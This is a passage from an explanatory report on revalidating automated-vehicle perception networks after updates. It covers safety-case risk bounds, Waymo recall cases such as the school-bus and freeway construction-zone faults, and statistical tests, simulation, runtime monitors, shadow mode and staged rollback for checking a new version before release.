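The last factor limits how often the dangerous situation arises, the middle one limits how often a dangerous pattern of perception errors occurs in that situation, and the first limits how often that pattern ends in a crash. The total risk from perception is the sum of the results for all hazards, plus an allowance for hazards the analysis missed. Engineers can treat this total as a budget to divide among the hazards.

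Salay and colleagues worked through one hazard, a stopped car ahead, for a car with a top speed of 40 km/h. A lidar detector called PointPillars processes ten scans a second. In the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds makes a collision unavoidable, which corresponds to five scans. The tracker drops a car only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the car at least 14 times. An approach lasts at most 55 scans. If the detector misses the car with probability $p$ in each scan, independently of the others, the probability of 14 or more misses is

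$$\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}\,p^{\,l}\,(1-p)^{55-l}$$

The value of $p$ was estimated by running the detector on real scans with a car ahead. Scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres were treated separately. The upper end of a 99% confidence interval was then used instead of the measured rate.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| **Test scans** | 1,479 | 67 |
| **Measured miss rate** | 5.2% | 4.5% |
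| **Upper bound on miss rate** | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| **Bound on 14 or more misses in one approach** | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| **Upper bound on share of scenes** | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two bounds by the shares of scenes gives a combined bound of about one dangerous series of misses per 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues cautiously assume that every such series causes a crash and that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres. Under these assumptions, the bound is equivalent to one crash per 5,000 kilometres or so. That rate is far too high for a real release, but the example shows how the calculation works.

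Crowded scenes contribute almost nine-tenths of this bound because the test set included few of them, although the detector missed fewer cars there. If engineers tested 1,479 crowded scans and found the same miss rate, the total bound would fall almost ninefold without any change to the network. A safety case of this kind can thus show that a company needs more test data rather than more retraining.

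After an update, engineers run the new network on the same scans and put the new miss rates into the formula. The hazard, the 14-miss threshold and the frequency of stopped cars also stay the same. This takes much less work than a new argument, but the result can be very sensitive to a single scan. If the new version missed the car in four of the 67 crowded scans instead of three, the total bound would rise more than fivefold. The extra miss could be due to chance, and engineers might reject a better network because of it.

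### When the new version fails in a new way

According to Salay and colleagues, the choice of network directly affects only the claims that bound single-scan errors. But their own definitions also require the safety case to claim, for each hazard, that the error pattern includes every dangerous error the particular network could produce. Changing the network can make that claim false.

In the stopped-car example, the pattern includes only missed detections. Salay and colleagues mention that misjudging the car's speed could also interrupt the braking, but they assume the detector gets everything else right once it has found the car. Suppose a retrained version finds the car in every scan but places it slightly farther away each time. Each box may still match the real car well enough to count as a detection, while the tracker calculates that the car is driving away. The measured miss rate and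 the calculated risk would both fall to zero, even though the vehicle using the detector would be more likely to crash.

A new version can also make as many errors as the old one but distribute them differently. The formula treats misses as independent, but Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. An update might, for example, make the detector reliable for ordinary cars but unable to detect one rare type that makes up 5.2% of the stopped cars in ordinary scenes. The measured miss rate would be the same as before, so the formula would still give about one dangerous series of misses in 87,000 approaches, although the true rate would be about one in 19.

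The situations a car encounters can also depend on its network. Salay and colleagues give the example of a driving system that avoids busy roads because its detector performs badly there. If a better detector lets the company remove that restriction, the car will meet crowded scenes more often, and the old estimate of how often it meets them will no longer apply. A slower network can also invalidate the 14-miss threshold, because that number assumes ten scans a second.

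So engineers can reuse the claims about the task only after checking that the new version's dangerous errors still fit the old patterns. Salay and colleagues propose a suitable test, although they intend it for building the safety case and not specifically for updates. Engineers simulate many randomly chosen approaches to a stopped car and examine every crash. If a crash occurs after fewer than 14 misses, the pattern is incomplete and the safety case needs a further claim with its own test data. Running this simulation for each new version would reveal the detector that makes stopped cars appear to move, provided that the simulated scans cause the same error as real ones.

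## The public record of corrections to automated vehicles

The recall reports that manufacturers file with NHTSA are the best public source on what happens after a safety risk is found in vehicles on the road. Waymo's reports are unusually precise about dates because the company owns all its robotaxis and knows which software each one runs. But NHTSA only publishes the reports, so the causes stated in them are Waymo's own account.

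| What the cars did | Vehicles recalled | First listed event to full deployment | Where Waymo puts the fault | Same kind of event afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hit a utility pole** | 672 | 16 days (May–June 2024) | Perception, combined with a gap in the map | None recorded |
| **Hit gates and chains** | 1,212 | Two years (December 2022–December 2024) | Detection or response, not separated | One during the rollout, none recorded later |
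| **Passed stopped school buses** | 3,067 | 56 days (September–November 2025) | Prediction and planning | Yes, by January 2026 |
| **Entered freeway construction zones** | 3,871 | 79 days (April–June 2026) | Perception, planning or both | Yes, from October 2026 |

None of the four reports mentions a neural network or retraining, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these corrections changed the weights of a perception network.

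### A pole, and sixteen gates and chains

In May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that had to coincide: the pole stood within the road, with no hard edge on the map between it and the driveable surface; the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score"; the pole was in the car's intended path; and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided. Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of the harm from hitting an object. If so, the car had detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it.

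Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and added the missing road edges to the map. Both changes reached the whole fleet within a few days of each other, so even a long period without pole collisions would not show which one had worked. The map change cannot break anything in the network, but it helps only where the map is complete.

Waymo took far longer to correct the problem behind its vehicles' collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo later told the agency of nine more, and none of the 16 caused an injury. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes them to how its automated driving system (ADS) detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". That covers both perception and planning, and Waymo does not say how many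 collisions it attributes to each.

The difference between 16 days and two years probably had more to do with how Waymo classified the events than with how hard the problems were to fix. A safety committee took up the pole collision the next day. Waymo had also noticed the gate collisions before NHTSA asked about them, but it treated them as an area for improvement and worked on them over several releases. The last release took seven weeks to reach every car. One collision happened during that time, on 11 December 2024, and Waymo does not say whether the car already had the new version. It says the release "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions but gives no figure.

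### A fault that arrived with an update

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off, and other drivers have to wait. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it said the car had first stopped, then driven across the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side.

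In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the behaviour to its software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and these features had not caused the problem before the release. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

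In this case, a planning feature became dangerous when the predictions it used changed. Waymo does not attribute the problem to perception, since the cars were stopping for the buses, and it says the sensors that detect people were fully functional throughout. The case still matters for perception updates because it is a real counterpart to the hypothetical planner that adds two metres to every distance.

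The first known event came on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Waymo decided 38 days later to send out a correction outside its normal release schedule. The first cars received it six days after that decision, and the rest over the following 12 days. Finding the cause and deciding to act took about two-thirds of the 56 days. Waymo mentions "successful validation" before the rollout but describes no tests, so the public record does not show whether six days was enough to test the correction.

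Since the correction, a Waymo car stays where it is for a school bus with active signals, even if the software calculates that the car is holding up another vehicle. The same release included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, but Waymo does not specify them.

### Whether the first correction was enough

In December 2025, Waymo said it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance", as Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*. But the school district in Austin, Texas, wanted the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure the cars would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

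Waymo's cars were still driving in Austin during the school run in January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, eight weeks after the correction had reached the whole fleet, one of them was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

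The immediate cause here was a person's wrong answer, which a change to the software's priorities could not have prevented. But the car requested that answer only because the software had not resolved the question. If the software could not determine whether the lights were flashing, that would be a weakness in perception. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not include the reason for the request.

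On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query investigates whether a recall remedy was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has not published the total number of incidents. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March.

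The first correction was clearly not enough to stop Waymo cars from passing school buses. Knowing that most incidents came after it doesn't show whether it helped, because the periods before and after it differ so much in length. Suppose that NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, with 40 of them in the nine weeks between the faulty release and the correction, or 4.4 a week. If the other 60 were spread over the 50 weeks up to the query, the rate would have fallen to 1.2 a week, a large improvement. But if all 60 happened before the middle of March, when the citations stopped according to Waymo, the rate would have been 3.5 a week for four months, and the correction would have achieved little.

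NHTSA also has to find out what caused the later incidents. The correction failed if the old conflict between priorities still caused them. If remote assistants or another part of the software caused them, the correction may have worked as intended, but Waymo stopped looking for causes too early.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

The freeway case is closer to a perception problem, and Waymo has tried to correct it at least three times. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones six times. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars "did not recognize" the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve how the cars responded to closures.

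On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Engineers would need to know which, because training a network to recognise cones more reliably does not help if the system has already detected the cones and the planner steers between them to avoid something else.

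The June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo changed the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes another car that, on 10 November, tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

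California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company halted freeway driving nationwide, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. It still had no final remedy at the end of November.

Published accounts of the autumn events are not enough to tell whether the June update helped. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also covers the sixth. The accounts do not divide the events between the two systems, so some of the cars involved may never have had the June remedy. They also don't give the distance that Waymo's cars drove on freeways in either period. But improving recognition, changing priorities and adding remote help did not together make the cars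 safe enough around closed lanes for California to let them continue.

Restricting where the cars drive was the fastest protection in this case and in another that spring. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes this as a failure to stop after detecting the water, so the fault lay in planning. That same day, Waymo barred all 3,791 affected vehicles from higher-speed roads at risk of flooding. NHTSA accepted this restriction only as an interim measure and required Waymo to file an amended report describing the actual remedy.

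### What recall files leave out

The date of a recall is a poor measure of how fast a company reacted. Waymo filed the pole recall four days after the correction had reached every car, the school bus recall 23 days after, and the gate recall four and a half months after. On 19 November 2026, it filed a recall for intersections where police direct traffic by hand, 13 days after completing the update. That recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the software lost track of the officer or retained the signal but did not follow it.

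Recall reports rarely reveal faults introduced by an update. For the pole, the gates, the flooded road and the freeway zones, Waymo gives production dates that go back to March 2022, so these faults do not appear to have come from one recent update. Only the school bus report traces the problem to a particular release, and that fault was conspicuous, with television footage and 12 citations. If the November 2025 correction had made the cars slightly worse at detecting cyclists at dusk, the school bus report would not show it, because a recall report lists only events of the kind that led to the recall.

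The record also doesn't show how many stopped school buses the cars met. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. They received the 12 citations within about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles had no school bus in them. If the cars met 1,000 stopped buses in that time, they received a citation at 1.2% of them, and if they met 100,000, at 0.012%. Growth in the fleet makes incident counts harder to interpret. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) shows that Waymo's recall of February 2024 covered 444 vehicles, about a tenth of the number in November 2026. With ten times as many cars, a fault that had become half as frequent per mile would still produce about five times as many incidents.

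CERTAIN, a project funded by the European Commission, is working on monitoring that could supply some of these numbers. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the project's aim as continuous safety assessment over a vehicle's lifetime, based on data from real driving. Today's periodic inspections were not designed for automated driving systems, whose software can change between inspections. The project has drawn up requirements for in-service monitoring and reporting with input from carmakers and approval authorities.

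In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving called the safety assessment of vehicles in use "conceptual, not yet operational". To judge an update, the authorities would need to know not only which incidents had occurred but also how often vehicles met the situation in question, such as a stopped school bus, and which software version each vehicle was running at the time. With these additional data, they could have compared Waymo's cars before and after 17 November 2025 within a few months. Even then, they would have learned of a failure only after cars had made the error in traffic.

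## Checking an updated network before release

Standards and approval rules mostly let the manufacturer decide how much regression an update may cause, so the manufacturer's own checks matter a great deal. The table lists, in order, the steps engineers would take in the earlier example of the valet parking car whose network fails to detect people crouching behind an open boot. The order is inferred, because each source covers only some of the steps, and several sources concern medical software or AI agents instead of cars.

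| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Restrict where or when the car drives | Waymo's practice in two recalls in 2026 |
| 2. Describe the risk as a slice that engineers can test | DENSO's parking project |
| 3. Fix limits before training, with a separate one for each grave error | Waymo's release reviews and a proposal for testing automated vehicles |
| 4. Compare the versions case by case | Research on model updates and medical software |
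| 5. Test on unseen data | Research on approving model changes, interviews at a carmaker |
| 6. Run the whole driving system in simulation | Waymo's practice |
| 7. Recheck monitors and thresholds | Mostly inferred from how monitors work |
| 8. Revise the safety case | UL 4600 |
| 9. Run the new version silently, then release it in stages with a way back | Waymo for the stages, research on AI agents for the rest |

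### Restricting the car and defining the risk

Retraining takes time, and the old version stays dangerous until engineers replace it. During such a period in spring 2026, Waymo restricted driving on flooded roads and on freeways. According to NHTSA, Waymo implemented the flooding restriction by tightening weather limits and changing maps, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

A car can follow either restriction using a map and a weather report, without recognising water or a closed lane. A restriction for the parking car should also work without the network having to recognise the hazard. A rule to stop near open boots would depend on the network recognising them. The operator would do better to run the service only in areas closed to pedestrians.

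Next, the engineers need a testable definition of the danger. DENSO's requirements are a useful model because they specify distances and times. At 2.8 metres per second, DENSO's parking car needs about 0.6 metres to stop once the brakes act. If sensing and reacting take half a second, it travels another 1.4 metres, so the detector has to find the person at least two metres ahead. With a margin, the detector could be required to find anyone crouching behind an open boot before the car is within 2.5 metres, and not lose them afterwards. The car records about nine images between 5 and 2.5 metres, so missing the person in one of them need not count as failing the encounter.

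Engineers should also define neighbouring slices, such as people standing behind a boot and open boots with only luggage behind them. Retraining is likely to change the network's outputs on these images too, because they resemble the new training data.

### A limit for each grave error

If engineers choose a target after seeing the results, they can easily choose one that the new version already meets. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle. The people responsible for each test method propose targets, a committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a safety board approves them and later decides on the release. Waymo's paper doesn't give the targets' values, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are.

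One obvious limit is a total risk score, in which engineers multiply the number of errors of each type by a weight for its severity. Suppose the two versions make these errors on the same test set:

| Error | Weight | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misses a person in the car's path** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Misses a person beside the path** | 3 | 60 | 30 |
| **Reports a person who isn't there** | 1 | 200 | 80 |
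| **Risk score** | | **780** | **670** |

The risk score falls by 14% even though the new version misses ten more people in the car's path, because the reduction in less serious errors outweighs those extra misses. With the other two weights unchanged, the score would rise only if the weight for the most serious error were above 21, and the test data cannot show whether 10 or 25 is the right weight. Any total risk score has this weakness, including that of the 12-type driving benchmark.

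Each type of grave error needs its own limit, and a network that exceeds one should fail however much it improves elsewhere. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a procedure that works this way. Testers apply fixed rules first, and a system that breaks any of them fails. They then evaluate the remaining systems by weighing likelihood against severity. Engineers could similarly use a weighted score to choose between versions of the network that meet every limit.

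Waymo's reviews are less strict about this. They require minimum scores for separate groups of scenarios, some involving pedestrians and cyclists, but none of the twelve criteria formally overrides the others. Favarò and colleagues say that failing a single indicator seldom decides whether a release is approved, though one event has blocked an entire release in the past.

### Repairs and breaks as evidence

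The ten extra misses in the table could come from the update breaking ten cases and repairing none, or breaking 50 and repairing 40. The first would be strong evidence of harm, while the second could easily be due to chance. Engineers can tell them apart only by comparing the versions case by case.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the cases whose outcome changed. If the update made no difference on average, each changed case would be equally likely to be a repair or a break, like a coin toss. For $r$ repaired cases and $b$ breaks, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

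$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(r,b)}\binom{r+b}{k}\Big/\,2^{\,r+b}$$

For 50 breaks and 40 repaired cases, $p$ is 0.34. For ten breaks and none repaired, it is 0.002.

Suppose an update repairs 30 cases in the whole test set and breaks 12. Then $p$ is 0.008, so chance alone would rarely produce an improvement this large. But among pedestrians in dim light, the update repairs two cases and breaks seven, and $p$ is 0.18. Since this is above the usual 5% threshold, a developer might report "no significant change for pedestrians" and release the update.

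A high $p$ doesn't show that the update is harmless, because with only nine changed cases the test can detect harm only if breaks far outnumber repairs. Even five breaks with no repairs would give a $p$ of 0.06. Seven breaks against two repairs are weak evidence that the update made the network worse for these pedestrians.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Engineers first choose a margin $\varepsilon$, the largest increase in the error rate they would accept. They then treat the update as unacceptable until the data show that the increase is smaller than $\varepsilon$. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this an ε-acceptability test and notes that setting $\varepsilon$ to zero turns it into a test of whether the new version is better. With $n$ independent cases, the update passes at 95% confidence if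 approximately

$$\frac{b-r}{n} + \frac{1.645}{n}\sqrt{\,b+r-\frac{(b-r)^2}{n}\,} < \varepsilon$$

If the dim-light slice contains 1,000 encounters, the error rate has risen by 0.5 percentage points and the left-hand side is 0.99. The formula is rough for so few changed cases, so engineers would use an exact method in practice. The update fails with a margin of 0.5 points but just passes with a margin of one point, so engineers have to choose the margin beforehand. If the old version missed 2% of these pedestrians, a margin of one point would let the new one miss 50% more.

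A harmless update can also fail if engineers test too few encounters. With five repaired cases and five breaks in 1,000 encounters, the bound is 0.52 points, slightly above the stricter margin. With 20 of each in 4,000 encounters, the bound would fall to 0.26 and the update would pass. So the test gives companies a reason to collect more data on the people most at risk, whereas under McNemar's test, harm is harder to detect in a small slice.

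Small accepted losses can also add up. If each update may raise the miss rate by 0.5 points, ten updates could raise it by five points without failing a test. The study of medical software calls this bio-creep and compares new candidates with the pool of previously approved models. For a car, engineers could keep one early version as a permanent reference, or set an absolute limit on the miss rate.

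*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) uses a different baseline, in which the model abstains from answering. For the parking car, the closest equivalent is keeping the restriction. A new version could be better than the old one but still not good enough to drive among pedestrians.

For the gravest errors, a company may want no breaks at all. If the true break rate is $q$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

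$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an update causes no new misses in 3,000 independent encounters, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate of new misses is below about 0.1%. A fleet with 50,000 such encounters a year could still have up to about 50 new misses annually. A single new miss in the 3,000 would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

### How much a test set is worth

The word "independent" is important here, because 3,000 consecutive images are just five minutes of video, and neighbouring images tend to give the same result. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases such data are worth with

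$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of images per recording and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same recording. Suppose 3,000 images come from 30 recordings of 100 images each. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about 275 independent images. Finding no breaks among them would bound the break rate at 1.1%, not 0.1%. If all images in a recording gave the same result, they would be worth 30, and the bound would be almost 10%.

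The simplest solution is to count each encounter as one case, using a rule like the 2.5-metre requirement. Separate encounters are still not fully independent if they took place in the same garage or involved the same three actors, so engineers should vary the locations and actors too.

Using a test set repeatedly also makes it less reliable. Suppose developers test 20 candidate networks, each just bad enough that it should fail. If each has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. On a shared test set the results are correlated, which lowers this figure. But developers also learn from each result. If a candidate fails on people in wheelchairs, they will add training images of wheelchairs, and the next version may improve more on the wheelchairs in the test set than on others.

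*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) treats this as a multiple testing problem. It considers the whole tree of modifications that developers might submit and limits the probability of approving any unacceptable one. The simplest way to do this is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, 5% becomes 0.25%, and engineers would need about 6,000 encounters without a failure, instead of 3,000, to support the same 0.1% bound on the failure rate. The paper's own procedures approved more of the acceptable modifications than existing approaches did.

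Developers can also keep two test sets, one to use freely during development and one that stays sealed until they have chosen a single candidate. The people who run the sealed test should report only whether the candidate passed, since details of its failures would help developers tune the next version to that set. But engineers also need to understand a failure, so after a failed test they may have to open the set, use it for development and record a new one. Babu and colleagues' interviews with the carmaker's engineers suggest that the sealed recordings must also come from different places than the training data.

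### Simulating the whole drive

An update that passes these tests can still make the car drive worse if the planner depended on the old network's errors. Engineers therefore have to test the complete driving system too. If they use a simulation, it has to include the new network or a realistic model of its errors, because giving the planner a perfect list of objects would not test the perception update.

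*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs candidate software through a set of simulated scenarios and measures collisions and serious injuries. Before starting driverless operation in a new domain, Waymo also runs the same software on a test track and compares the results with the simulation. Repeating this comparison after a large perception update would make sense, although the paper does not include this suggestion.

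Measuring collisions matters because a car can complete its task unsafely. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, points out that studies of forgetting after updates usually measure how well a system still performs its tasks, which does not show that previously safe behaviour is still safe. For example, a parking car that passes ten centimetres from a child before reaching its bay has still completed its task.

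Simulated images can also mislead engineers about how well the network works. In their work on perception updates, Li and colleagues took a network trained on real street scenes and ran it in the CARLA simulator. Its score for marking roads and other areas fell from 0.501 to 0.178 out of 1. An object detector's score fell from 0.466 to 0.011, so it recognised almost nothing. A crash in such a simulation would be little evidence of how the detector behaves on the road.

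More realistic images reduce this problem but may not solve it. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) give the example of a steering network that outputs the same angle for a real scene and its synthetic copy, but relies on lane markings in the real image and on an artefact in the sky in the copy. The matching outputs would suggest that the simulation is valid, yet the network could behave quite differently in the next scene.

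One method checks whether a network relies on the same parts of a real image and its generated copy. For each image, it searches for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that change most are used to map the parts of the image that were decisive, and the two maps are then compared. In tests of three perception systems on images from ten generators, agreement between the outputs was at best weakly and inconsistently related to agreement between the maps. In a control test with a planted difference, the method found the difference, but comparing the outputs did not.

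The three systems estimated steering angles, drivable areas and lane lines, so the study does not show how common the problem is for pedestrian detectors. Its measure also applies to one fixed network at a time. Retraining can change which parts of an image the network relies on, so a simulator that was realistic enough for the old version may not be realistic enough for the new one.

### Monitors, thresholds and the safety case

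A runtime monitor may depend on the old network in ways that are easy to overlook. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor that predicts when the detector YOLOv8l will miss a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose image network and raises an alarm when the two diverge. They trained it on images labelled according to whether YOLOv8l had found everyone.

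Retraining the detector would change its internal features and which images it gets wrong, so the monitor would probably also need retraining and a new alarm threshold. This is an inference, since Zimmermann and colleagues kept the detector fixed throughout.

The detector found 64.3% of the people across all the test images, and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. The monitor doesn't find people the detector has missed, so the car still has to slow down or stop when an alarm sounds. But the threshold allows false alarms on 5% of the images where the detector has found everyone. At ten images a second, that is about one false alarm every two seconds, which is too many for a car to brake at every alarm. If an update doubled the false alarm rate, engineers might raise the threshold, which would also suppress some correct alarms.

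Other monitors depend less on the network's internals. The monitor in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) compares the list of objects from a camera network with the list from a lidar network, and reports a problem if the lists differ on something close to the car. Engineers would not have to retrain this monitor after an update, but its threshold for how far the lists may differ comes from tests during development. If a new camera network placed people slightly nearer, the old threshold could cause false alarms. Aslam and colleagues tested the method only with a model car in a laboratory.

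The detector's confidence cut-off also needs checking. Engineers should set all thresholds on development data, then freeze the network, monitors and thresholds and run the sealed test on them together, because changing a threshold afterwards creates an untested version.

The results then replace the old evidence in the safety case, where each limit should correspond to a claim. Engineers must also check that the error patterns described in the argument and any reused proof still apply to the new version. Unfamiliar inputs on the road can start the process again. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detecting them can lead to retraining the network and its monitor and revising the safety case, including the operational design domain.

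### Silent running

Before the new version controls a car, engineers can run it beside the old one on live sensor data. The old version keeps controlling the car, which records the new version's output without acting on it. This is called silent running or shadow mode. Aslam and colleagues write that Tesla announced a shadow mode in response to a 2016 accident in which its Autopilot failed to detect a white-sided lorry against a bright sky.

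*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) studied embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a body such as a robot. It found an average of 17 cases of drifting behaviour and eight of unstable retrying per experimental run that isolated tests had missed. The retrying problems appeared only with live timing. A perception network can also have timing problems, for example when another program uses the same processor, but these counts do not apply to cars.

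Running the new version silently alongside the old one is an efficient way to find breaks, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The two versions disagree on every break, so if they disagree in 1% of 100,000 encounters, reviewers have to examine only those 1,000 to find every break and every repaired case. The method cannot find people whom both versions miss, so it can show whether the new version is better than the old one but not whether it is safe.

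Silent running is also slow to collect data on rare situations. If the whole fleet passes 20 crouching people a day, recording 3,000 encounters takes 150 days. Engineers would have to stage most of these encounters on a test site and use silent running mainly to look for common situations that the new network handles worse than the old one. A car already on sale may not have enough computing power to run both networks, in which case the company could replay recorded data on its own computers.

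Another limitation is that every image is recorded while the old version controls the car. If the new version would have braked earlier, the recording does not show what the cameras would have seen next. Only simulation or a real release can test that.

### Staged release and the way back

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a release in four states. Developers freeze a candidate, test it, run it within set limits and adopt it permanently only if it meets criteria they fixed in advance. The limited run, often called a canary release, needs an explicit stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it. If developers change the candidate during the run, they must treat the changed version as a new candidate and start again.

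Favarò and colleagues describe a similar approach at Waymo, which schedules each release in advance and introduces the new version to the fleet gradually in each city. Waymo also caps the total mileage and divides it among cities, since conditions such as heavy rain differ between them. For the parking car, an operator could start with one garage and an attendant who can stop the cars.

A short first stage on a small part of the fleet can catch frequent faults but will usually miss rare ones. If Waymo had first given its faulty release of August 2025 to 5% of its cars for two weeks, those cars would have driven about 200,000 miles. At the fleet's actual rate of one school bus citation per 1.2 million miles, the chance of at least one citation would have been about 15%. A 95% chance would have required 3.6 million miles, or 36 weeks of driving by those cars. Waymo might also have noticed events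 that led to no citation, so its real chance of finding the fault was probably better.

If a company releases a new network in November and compares its results on the road with the old one's from August, darkness and rain could hide an improvement or look like a regression. A fairer comparison uses cars running the old version in the same places during the same weeks. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that staged release is standard for ordinary software but that researchers have done little formal work on it for models facing changing conditions.

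If the new version reaches the stop condition, the cars should return to the old one. This return can fail if developers have not tested it. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), which also concerns embodied agents, describes a simple design that marks a crashed trial as failed but leaves the trial version running. The paper's solution restores the old version before reporting the error, and the paper includes a test that deliberately crashes the trial. A car company should likewise test the return to the old version after both normal and interrupted installations.

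A rollback has to restore the network, its monitors and its thresholds together, because the old network has not been tested with the new thresholds. The parking car's old version also fails to detect crouching people. If the operator has already let the cars back into areas with pedestrians, it has to bar them from those areas again at the same moment as the rollback. This last step is inferred directly from the reason for the update.

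Monitoring should continue after the last car has received the new version. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's school bus correction almost a year after the installation finished. An operator that had lifted every restriction and deleted the old package by then would have had fewer ways to respond.
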